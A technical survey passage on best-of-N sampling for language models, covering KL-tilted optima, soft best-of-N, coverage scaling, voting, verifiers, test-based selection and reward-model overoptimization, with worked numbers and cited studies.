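Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, so that a single draw tends to score higher. Liu and colleagues explain that training on the score alone can carry the model far from its starting point and lead it to exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence and look for the distribution q that maximizes

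E_q[r(y)] − λ · KL(q‖p)

The constant λ sets how many points of score one nat is worth. The best possible q is

q_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution. With λ = 1, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability by a further 2.7, and with λ = 0.5 by 7.4. To check that q_λ is the optimum, replace r(y) in the objective with λ·log(q_λ(y)·Z/p(y)), which is the same quantity rearranged. The objective becomes

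λ log Z − λ · KL(q‖q_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_λ, so q_λ is the unique best choice.

Best-of-N also multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that rises with its score. This factor is N·u^(N−1), or equivalently N·exp((N−1)·log u), where u is the score's percentile. Best-of-N is therefore exactly the optimum of a KL-penalized objective in which the reward is log u and λ is 1/(N−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that it exactly matches the optimum for the original score only if log u increases linearly with the score. For that to happen, the scores must have a maximum and become exponentially rarer below it, but a reward model's scores need not follow this distribution.

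For other distributions, a fair test is to compare the average scores of the two methods at the same KL divergence. Mroueh proves a limit that applies to any method. If the generator's scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with a standard deviation of σ, then

gain in average score ≤ σ · √(2·KL)

When the scores are normal, the tilted distribution reaches this limit exactly, because tilting raises their mean without changing their spread. At best-of-4's divergence from the generator, the limit is a gain of 1.13 standard deviations, and best-of-4 gains 1.03, or 91% of that. At N = 1,000, the limit is 3.44 and best-of-N gains 3.24, or 94%. So with normal scores, no other method can gain much more without moving farther from the generator. These percentages compare best-of-N with the ideal optimum, which a real training run only approximates. Gao and colleagues found that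 reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N.

Best-of-N is even closer to optimal if the aim is to beat a single draw as often as possible. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that the optimal distribution multiplies probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(c·u), where the constant c sets the divergence. At the divergence of best-of-2, the optimal distribution wins 67.6% of the time and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. The gap is smaller for larger N.

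The two methods can also be far apart. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses an example with three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.820 | |
| Generator | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.239 |
| Tilted distribution at the same KL | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.318 |

Best-of-4 achieves only about two-thirds of the possible gain. It uses only the ranking of the answers, so it moves a lot of probability to B, which is slightly better than A. The tilted distribution also depends on how much better each answer is, so it moves nearly all of the extra probability to C.

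Theorists have also proved that the two methods converge as answers get longer. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) assumed that the generator draws each token independently and that an answer's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. Balasundaram and Rameshwar let each token depend on a fixed number of earlier ones and let the score depend on neighbouring contexts. In their result, the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by answer length, approaches zero.

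These theorems are a weak guide to practice. A reward model that scores a whole argument doesn't sum local scores, and a small divergence per token can add up to a large one over a long answer. The number of samples the theorems require grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 300 tokens needs about 20 samples, and one of 3,000 tokens needs about ten trillion. The calculation for normally distributed scores is a better guide for ordinary values of N, provided the scores are roughly normal.

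### Soft best-of-n

A small change to the last step of best-of-N makes it approach the tilted distribution for any score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* draws N answers as usual but then picks the winner at random, choosing answer i with probability

exp(r(yᵢ)/λ) / [ exp(r(y₁)/λ) + … + exp(r(y_N)/λ) ]

The four answers to the train question scored −0.6, 1.1, 2.3 and 2.6. With λ = 1, soft best-of-N picks them with probabilities of 2%, 11%, 37% and 50%, so the fourth answer's small lead over the third has only a small effect. With λ = 0.1, it picks the fourth answer 95% of the time. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes ordinary best-of-N, and as λ grows without limit, it becomes a single draw from the generator.

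The tilted distribution divides each answer's weight, exp(r/λ), by the average weight over everything the generator might write. Soft best-of-n divides it by the average weight in the sample, which gets closer to the true average as N grows. For a fixed λ and a finite set of possible answers, the paper proves that the KL divergence from soft best-of-n to the tilted distribution is at most a constant divided by N. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound is

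KL(q_λ ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ sinh(1/(2λ))² / N

where sinh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. With λ = 0.5 and N = 64, this is about 0.02 nats. With λ = 0.1, the bound at N = 64 is 86 nats, which is useless, and getting it down to 0.1 nats would take about 55,000 samples. The expected score also approaches that of the tilted distribution, with a relative shortfall of at most a constant divided by N. The constants grow rapidly as λ shrinks, so the result gives no guarantee for ordinary best-of-N, where λ is effectively zero.

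The paper also argues that the 1/N rate cannot be improved in general, but convergence appears faster in a simple case. With two equally likely answers scored 0 and 1, and λ = 1, summing over the possible samples gives a divergence of 0.030 nats at N = 2, 0.0066 at N = 4 and 0.0015 at N = 8. Each doubling of N cuts the divergence by more than a factor of four, whereas a 1/N rate would halve it. The theorem is safe to use as an upper limit on the error, but the actual error may be much smaller.

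Soft selection requires a choice of λ that suits the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on soft best-of-n as halving λ, while best-of-N is unchanged because the order stays the same. A value of λ tuned for one reward model may therefore be wrong for another. However, λ lets the developer adjust how strongly the score influences the choice without changing N, which is one reason to consider soft selection when the reward model is unreliable.

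### What selection cannot do

Best-of-N returns an answer only if the generator has just written it. The chance that a particular answer y appears at least once in N draws is at most N times its probability, so

q(y) ≤ N · p(y)

This cap holds however highly the reward model scores y. The tilted distribution has no such cap, so it can make a rare answer millions of times more likely if λ is small and the score is high enough. Neither method can produce an answer whose probability is exactly zero. When the software samples only from the most likely tokens, this rules out any text that needs an excluded token, however large N is.

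The same cap applies to any feature of an answer, but it still allows large changes. Suppose 1% of the generator's answers end with a joke, and the reward model scores all of these above the rest. Best-of-64 then returns an answer with a joke whenever the sample contains one, which happens 47% of the time. The KL divergence is still no more than 3.17 nats, so readers can notice a large difference even when the divergence is modest.

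Selection also treats each answer as a single unit. If one candidate proves only the first half of a theorem correctly and another only the second, best-of-N cannot combine the correct halves. It returns one of the candidates, including its mistake.

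## Finding a good answer and recognising it

Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the sample contains one and the selector, usually a reward model, picks it. The probability of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(sample contains a correct answer) × P(selector picks one | sample contains one)

The first factor is coverage, also known as pass@N. The two factors can be very different. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 98% coverage on MATH, a collection of competition problems, when given enough samples, but its most common answer is correct for only about 43% of the problems. A selector that returns the most common answer therefore has a second factor of about 0.44, and extra samples can increase the first factor by almost nothing.

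### How coverage grows with N

If each independent draw solves a problem with probability p, all N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For small p, reaching 95% coverage takes about 3/p draws, or 29 draws when p = 0.1 and nearly 3,000 when p = 0.001.

Problems in a test set have different values of p, and the average p predicts coverage poorly. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.001, which gives an average of 0.0505. The last column of the table shows what coverage would be if every problem had p = 0.0505.

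| N | Easier half | Harder half | Whole set | If every problem had p = 0.0505 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

After about 100 draws the easier half is solved, and all further progress comes from the harder half. Real problem sets behave similarly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage at N = 10 if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar's calculation from the success rates on the individual problems gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

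The obvious way to measure coverage at N = 100 is to draw 100 answers and see whether any is correct, but for a single problem this gives only a yes or a no. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used a less noisy formula from a 2021 OpenAI paper on code generation. They drew M answers, with M at least as large as N, and counted the C correct ones. The estimate for one problem is then

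coverage at N = 1 − (M − C choose N) / (M choose N)

where "M choose N" is the number of ways to pick N answers out of M. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct. There are 252 possible groups of five, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so the estimated coverage at N = 5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − p)^5 would give only 67%. That shortcut is too low on average because coverage is a concave function of p, so errors in the estimate of p pull the result down more than they push it up. The counting formula has no such bias, since any group of five is a fair sample of five independent draws.

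### Ten thousand attempts

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per problem on four tasks: 128 grade-school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K, 128 problems from MATH, 130 problems that require a proof in the formal language Lean, and CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. On a fifth task, SWE-bench Lite, a model has to repair reported faults in real software. They drew only 250 attempts per fault on this task because each attempt is a long exchange between the model and its editing tools.

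| Generator | Task | One attempt | Coverage | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% | 250 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 27% | 98% | 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% | 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% | 10,000 |

Given enough attempts, a much weaker model solved more of the SWE-bench Lite issues than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Repetition doesn't always help. No model in the Pythia family solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

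These figures are for oracle selection, which counts a fault as solved if any of the 250 repairs passes the benchmark's tests. A programmer with a newly reported fault may not have such tests. The tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that gave inconsistent results on the same repair. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems they checked had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct.

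Coverage on MATH may also overstate ability because a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches, and many answers are small whole numbers. A model that wrote the right number by chance once in 2,000 attempts would have 99% coverage at N = 10,000 without being able to solve the problem. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems, all with the right final answer, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. That result is reassuring for a capable model on easy problems, but it is weak evidence that a model with 160 million parameters reasons validly on hard ones.

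### Why coverage follows a power law

Coverage in these experiments often rose steadily with each tenfold increase in N. Brown and colleagues fitted many of the curves with the formula coverage ≈ exp(a·N^b), where a and b are negative constants. When coverage is high, the fraction of unsolved problems is therefore roughly proportional to N^b, which falls as N grows.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is odd here. If one draw solves a problem with probability p, all N draws fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Each extra draw cuts that probability by the same factor, so it falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. They checked the individual MATH problems with the Pythia models and found that failure fell exponentially on each, even though the average over all 128 followed a power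 law.

The very hard problems reconcile the two. After N draws, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If there are enough such problems at every level of difficulty, the average falls only as fast as this remainder shrinks. To calculate the rate, suppose the density of problems near p = 0 is C·p^(b−1), with C and b positive constants. For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), so the unsolved fraction is approximately

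∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np) dp = C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number for a given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions: if −log(coverage) follows a power law with exponent b, the density of problems near zero must have this shape.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved fraction is exactly 1/(N + 1). Nine draws leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 draws leave 1%. With b = 1/2, halving the unsolved fraction takes four times as many draws, and with b = 1/4 it takes sixteen times as many.

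The exponent therefore depends on the problems as well as the generator, and a developer can estimate it from the success rates on individual problems. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, the relative error of this method was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the coverage curve. Extrapolating very far is still risky. The test set with two kinds of problem has none with p below 0.001, so its unsolved fraction eventually falls exponentially, as 0.5 × 0.999^N. The same happens with any finite set once N is large enough, if the generator can solve every problem. If it cannot, coverage levels off below 100%.

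### When the samples are too alike

Independent samples can still repeat the same answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyzed 256 solutions that a one-billion-parameter Llama model generated for each of 500 MATH problems. They calculated the effective number of final answers as 1/Σf², where f is the share of solutions that give a particular answer. If half of a large sample gives one answer and the rest are all different, the effective number is about 4. The median over the 500 problems was about 13.

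The coverage formula still holds when attempts repeat the same idea, because it depends only on p. But if a generator begins 99% of its attempts with the same mistaken idea, p cannot be much above 1%. Raising the temperature may change the wording more than the idea. *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduces PlanSearch, a method that varies the ideas directly. The model writes observations about a programming problem, combines them into different plans, and turns each plan into a program. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench problems, coverage at N = 200 was 77.0%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary repeated sampling.

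Suppose there are ten possible plans, one of which leads to a correct program half the time, while the others never do. If the generator nearly always picks a bad plan, coverage over ten draws is close to zero. If it picks a plan at random for each draw, p is 0.05 and coverage is 40%. If it tries each plan once, coverage is 50%. In this example, most of the gain from this approach comes from giving the good plan a fair chance, and a little more comes from not repeating plans.

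A second model adds less variety than one might expect, because models tend to fail on the same problems. In Iyengar's analysis, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, whereas it would have added about 5 if their failures had been independent.

Another idea is to show the model its failed attempt so that it tries something else. In the theorem-proving experiments of *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), neither error messages nor written reflection clearly beat plain retrying in success rate per sample. With DeepSeek-Prover, a model trained to write formal proofs, the success rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower whenever the prompt contained the model's own failed proof. The analysis was exploratory and covered only two models, but it gives some support to sampling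 each answer independently.

Bay and Yearick also derive a "correlation ceiling", which is easy to mistake for a limit on best-of-N. It concerns the accuracy of a benchmark score. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, then n attempts per problem carry as much information about the benchmark average as

n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent attempts. This can never exceed 1/ρ. Their estimates of ρ were between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at each problem are worth only about two. Nearly all of this correlation arises because some problems are harder than others. When they repeated the sampling in separate sessions, attempts at a given problem were almost uncorrelated. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore add problems rather than samples, but someone who needs one correct answer to one problem can still gain from the thousandth draw.

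### A small error rate can spoil a large sample

A selector has a harder job when correct answers are rare. Suppose a check accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and the program returns one of the accepted answers at random. Each draw is correct and accepted with probability a = τp, and it is accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the chance of returning a correct answer is

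(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The bracketed term is the chance that the check accepts at least one answer, and a/s is the fraction of accepted answers that are correct. As N grows, the bracketed term approaches 1, but a/s does not change.

The table shows this formula's results for the test set, with p = 0.1 for half the problems and p = 0.001 for the rest. The check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

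| N | Coverage | Correct answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 33% | 22% |
| 100 | 55% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 25% |

At N = 1,000, a sample from one of the harder problems contains on average one correct answer and about 100 wrong ones that pass the check. The program then returns a correct answer less than 1% of the time. To be right half the time on these problems, it would need a check that accepts no more than about 0.09% of wrong answers. In general, the check's false acceptance rate has to be about as low as the generator's success rate, which is a very strict requirement on the problems where a large N adds coverage.

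A reward model ranks answers and has no fixed threshold for accepting them. When N is very large, best-of-N therefore picks an answer from the extreme top of the score distribution, and its success rate approaches the fraction of answers there that are correct. That fraction can be higher or lower than the fraction among lower-scoring answers.

### Voting

When answers end in a number or another short result, a program can choose without a reward model by returning the most common result. This method, called majority voting or self-consistency, works well when wrong answers are scattered. If 30% of a generator's solutions to a problem reach the right number and no wrong number appears more than 10% of the time, a vote over many solutions will almost always return the right number. If another 40% of the solutions reach the same wrong number, the vote will almost always return that one instead,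 even though nearly every sample of ten solutions includes the right number.

With enough samples, voting therefore succeeds on exactly the problems where the generator's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick found that the one-billion-parameter Llama model's most common answer was correct on 45% of problems. Voting accuracy came close to 45% by about 64 samples and hardly changed afterwards, while coverage kept rising, to 88% at N = 256. Voting was still much more accurate than a single sample, which was right about 27% of the time. More than half of the problems voting solved were ones the model got wrong in most attempts, but the wrong answers were too scattered for any one of them to outvote the right answer.

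Score-weighted voting combines the two kinds of evidence. The program adds up the reward model's scores for all the solutions that reach the same result and returns the result with the highest total. This would have helped with the earlier question about the train, where best-of-4 chose a neatly presented wrong answer. The sigmoid turns the four scores into 0.35, 0.75, 0.91 and 0.93. The two solutions that reached 1 hour 35 minutes total 1.66, while the wrong answer of 1 hour 45 minutes has only 0.93. An ordinary vote would also have been right here. But suppose five of seven solutions share a wrong result and score 0.2 each, while the other two are correct and score 0.9 each. An ordinary vote would then choose the wrong result, while the weighted vote would choose the correct one by 1.8 to 1.0.

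Weighting doesn't solve the problem of rare correct answers. In a large sample, an answer's total is proportional to its frequency times its average score. A correct answer that appears 1% of the time can beat a wrong one that appears 40% of the time only if its average score is more than 40 times as high. If scores are probabilities, the wrong answer must average less than 0.025, even if the correct one averages 1.

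Brown and colleagues compared ordinary voting, best-of-N and score-weighted voting on their collections of 10,000 solutions, using an openly available reward model called ArmoRM. All three methods levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method that gained most between 100 and 10,000 samples rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage, the accuracy that oracle selection would achieve, rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The gap grew from 42 points to 57 because all three methods seldom selected the rare correct solutions in the larger samples.

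Voting also needs a way to tell when two answers agree. This is easy for numbers but not for essays, and two correct programs may not share a single line of code. For open-ended writing, a learned score is often the only practical way to choose an answer.

### What trained selectors have achieved

In early experiments at OpenAI, Cobbe and colleagues found that choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier improved results on GSM8K about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy with their six-billion-parameter verifier rose until N reached 400 and then began to fall. Taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions improved accuracy further, because it makes the result depend less on a single score.

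Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that the verifier was often relying on coarse signs of quality instead of checking the solution thoroughly. With few training problems, selecting answers with the verifier was no better than taking a single answer from the fine-tuned model.

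Nakano and colleagues tested selection on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Such questions have no single correct answer, so human evaluators compared pairs of answers. They preferred the best of 64 answers from a 175-billion-parameter model to a human demonstrator's answer 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is more reliable because both sets of answers were similar in style and included references. The model had learned to browse and answer by imitating these demonstrators, and one would not normally expect imitation alone to beat them.

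The evaluators preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, well below the 98.5% expected from the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model helped less, with evaluators preferring its answers to the original model's 58% of the time. One possible reason is that the 64 attempts together visited many more websites before the reward model chose an answer.

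### Verifiers that reason before scoring

A generative verifier writes out a check, perhaps by redoing the calculation, before giving its verdict, instead of outputting a score directly. It can write a longer check for a harder answer, and a program can run several checks and combine the verdicts. However, a written check can take as much computation as a new answer. Iyengar cites a 2025 study by Singhi and colleagues on dividing a compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. In their fitted rule, the best number of solutions grows as the budget to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grows as the budget to the power 0.39. A budget ten times as large would therefore call for about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many checks of each.

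Repeated checking helps only if it corrects mistakes instead of repeating them. Iyengar tested this on published verdicts from eight language models that had judged solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to MATH problems and to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For each check, a program chose one of the eight judges at random.

On MATH, using the majority of nine calls instead of a single call raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct solutions and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding judges often confirmed the error. The extra calls changed final accuracy by no more than 0.3 points. On GPQA, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong solutions by a quarter, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

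Iyengar derives that repeated checks make results worse in large samples if majority voting among the judges multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right ones. A developer can measure both rates on a few hundred labeled answers before adding more checks.

No selector in these experiments was best on both MATH and GPQA. A system called Weaver combines the outputs of many imperfect verifiers into one score. Picking the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH for N between 4 and 64, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, while a single call to a judge gave 46% to 49%.

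A selector's error rate also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared 17 models on the HumanEval programming problems. The benchmark's original tests accepted 1.5% of the incorrect programs by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those by GPT-4o, whose mistakes were presumably subtler. In a similar comparison, most reward models also accepted a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong answers at a fixed threshold. The effect disappeared when the threshold was adjusted for each generator, which suggests that the stronger model's right and wrong answers had both scored higher. Such a shift is harmless in best-of-N, which has no threshold and compares answers from the same generator.

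### Selection by running tests

Programs are easier to check than essays because a computer can run them. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) used coding problems to ask whether several attempts by a small model can replace one attempt by a large one. They gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen coding model eight attempts at each problem and ran the resulting programs on tests available to the selector. From the programs that passed, they chose the one with the highest average log-probability per token, then used separate hidden tests to judge whether it was correct.

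| Benchmark | 7B model, eight attempts | 32B model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

The smaller model needed less than a quarter of the memory and finished 1.3 to 5.9 times faster on an Nvidia B200 processor. The larger model could also make eight attempts, so the comparison is about memory and speed rather than which model is more capable.

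The substitution works when the smaller model can still find the same solutions, though less reliably. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model trailed the 32B model by 8.7 points on a single attempt but by only 1.4 points in coverage at N = 50. On LiveCodeBench, its coverage was 5.7 points lower, so for some of these problems even 50 attempts produced no correct program to select. Compression had a smaller effect. Storing a 27-billion-parameter model at one bit per weight lowered its single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 points but changed coverage at N = 50 by no more than 1.5 points. Testing two to four attempts was enough to recover the lost accuracy.

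In practice, good tests may not exist. On BigCodeBench, a 7B model's program was correct 46.3% of the time with one attempt. Selecting from 50 attempts raised this to 67.9% using the visible tests supplied with the benchmark, but only to 53.5% using tests the model wrote itself, which is a third of the gain.

To find where accuracy was lost, Galanti and colleagues considered an ideal selector that uses only the record of which tests each program passes. Even this selector cannot distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one that passes the same tests. With 500 attempts, its accuracy was 5.4 to 18.6 points below coverage, depending on the benchmark, and the actual selector's accuracy was a further 4.3 to 7.7 points lower. A better way to combine the test results could recover only the second, smaller loss. Recovering the rest would require tests that expose more mistakes.

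The next table compares the main coverage measurements with the accuracy of a real selector. The Qwen rows are for the one-bit model with the benchmark's visible tests.

| Generator | Task | N | Selector | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 10,000 | Vote | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 256 | Vote | 88% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | HumanEval+ | 50 | Tests | 98% | 94% |
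| Qwen3.6-27B | BigCodeBench | 50 | Tests | 72% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LiveCodeBench | 50 | Tests | 35.4% | 34.9% |

The rows differ in generator, task and N, so they don't rank the selectors. On LiveCodeBench, the tests already find nearly every correct program, so only a better generator or more attempts would help. On MATH-500, the generator has written a correct answer to most of the problems that the vote gets wrong, so a better selector could improve the results.

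### Why a perfect ranking is enough

Reward-model benchmarks usually report accuracy, the fraction of answer pairs that the model puts in the right order. If a reward model orders every pair correctly, the answer it scores highest among N is also the best of them by true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) uses this fact to contrast best-of-N with reinforcement learning, for which a perfect ranking isn't enough.

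Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a generator writes one of two answers with equal probability, and the better answer scores 1 while the worse one scores 0. In a simple model with one adjustable number per answer, the training signal for the better answer is its probability times how far its score is above the average, or 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. If the scores are 0.50 and 0.49 instead, the signal is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025. Best-of-N returns the same answer in both cases, but the reinforcement learning signal is 100 times weaker in the second.

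Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores over the generator's answers. If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would fix the two-answer example, but it doesn't help when a reward model gives widely different scores to answers the generator almost never writes and nearly equal scores to the ones it usually writes.

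They tested the idea by training the language model Pythia-2.8B against several reward models, with all scores put on a common scale. A strong reward model stood in for the true reward. A modified version of it ranked every pair correctly but gave scores close together, with a variance of 0.11. Another reward model ranked only 66% of pairs of the generator's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Over six passes of training, true reward rose much more slowly with the perfect ranker than with the less accurate models. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model eventually steers the generator towards answers that score well without being better.

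The result for best-of-N applies only to a perfect ranking. When the ranking is imperfect, average accuracy can also mislead, because best-of-N depends most on how the reward model orders the top answers. Suppose a generator writes 100 different answers with equal probability, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 98% of all pairs correctly. With N = 64, however, the sample includes the worst answer 47% of the time, and best-of-N then returns it. A developer who plans to use large samples should therefore measure how often the top-scoring answers are good, as well as how often the reward model orders random pairs correctly.

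### How laboratories have used parallel samples

Anthropic combined parallel sampling with a learned scoring model in results published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Claude scored 84.8% on GPQA with computation equivalent to 256 independent samples, compared with 78.2% for one attempt. For its best result on software repairs, Anthropic first discarded attempts that failed the visible tests and then used a scoring model to rank the rest. Anthropic presented parallel sampling as research and did not offer it to customers at the time.

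More recently, Galanti and colleagues, all at Apple, have argued that the method suits personal devices. A data center can fill spare capacity with other customers' requests, but a laptop answering one person leaves much of its processor idle. To generate a token, the computer must read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve several answers. Extra answers therefore add little time until arithmetic, instead of memory traffic, becomes the bottleneck.

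On two Apple laptop chips, the 7B Qwen model needed two to four attempts to match one attempt by a 14B model, but it was still faster and used less energy on all four benchmarks. A 3B model needed 16 attempts on LiveCodeBench, which made it slower than the 14B model and increased its energy use. The savings depended on having tests that could identify a correct program.

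## Why more samples can make the chosen answer worse

A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but also a bad answer that the reward model overrates. As N grows, the true reward of the chosen answer may keep rising, level off or fall, depending on the kind of error in the scores. If it levels off, the extra samples waste computation. Cobbe and colleagues found that the chosen answers got worse when their verifier chose among more than 400 solutions.

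### What noise can explain

Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward X plus a random error Z:

score = X + Z

If X and Z are independent and both normally distributed, a high score is partly merit and partly luck. Among answers with score s, the average true reward is

E[X | score = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the apparent gain that is real. It is the slope of the line that best predicts X from the score, which equals the covariance of X and the score divided by the score's variance. The covariance is Var(X) because Z is unrelated to X. Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed, as long as it is always small. They call the effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once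 people make it a target.

In the following table, the true reward and the error both have a variance of 1, so half of the apparent gain is real.

| N | Gain in score | Gain in true reward | Gain with error-free scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

If the error had nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth of the apparent gain would be real, and best-of-64 would raise true reward by 0.74. But true reward would still rise with every increase in N, so noise of this kind cannot explain a fall in true reward.

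### An experiment with a stand-in for people

To measure a fall in true reward, researchers need to know the true reward of many answers, and collecting that many human judgments is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges and called it the gold model. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers, marked the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and used 90% of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by best-of-N with a small reward model and scored the winners with the gold model. The generator was usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on answers written by people.

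The winners' average gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curve in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, which for best-of-N depends only on N. The gain in gold score was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly that slope falls. The slope at d is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The formula was chosen after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it predicted the results of a later experiment with N up to 60,000 well.

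For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to N of about 147.

| N | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The fall is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. With these coefficients, the gain would not disappear until N reached about 24 million. A developer who uses seven times the optimal number of samples loses 5% of the gain, so the wasted computation is probably a bigger problem than the lower answer quality.

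Results for individual questions vary widely around the averages. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a reward model with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge", the usual solution, as the best of 10 answers. The gold model scored it 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which scored −0.34 and still won at N = 1,000. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model therefore makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures loss of agreement with that model, not with people. Gao and colleagues note that their setup also leaves out cases where human judgments don't reflect what people really want.

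### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Both α and β changed roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reward model's size, and β fell as the model grew.

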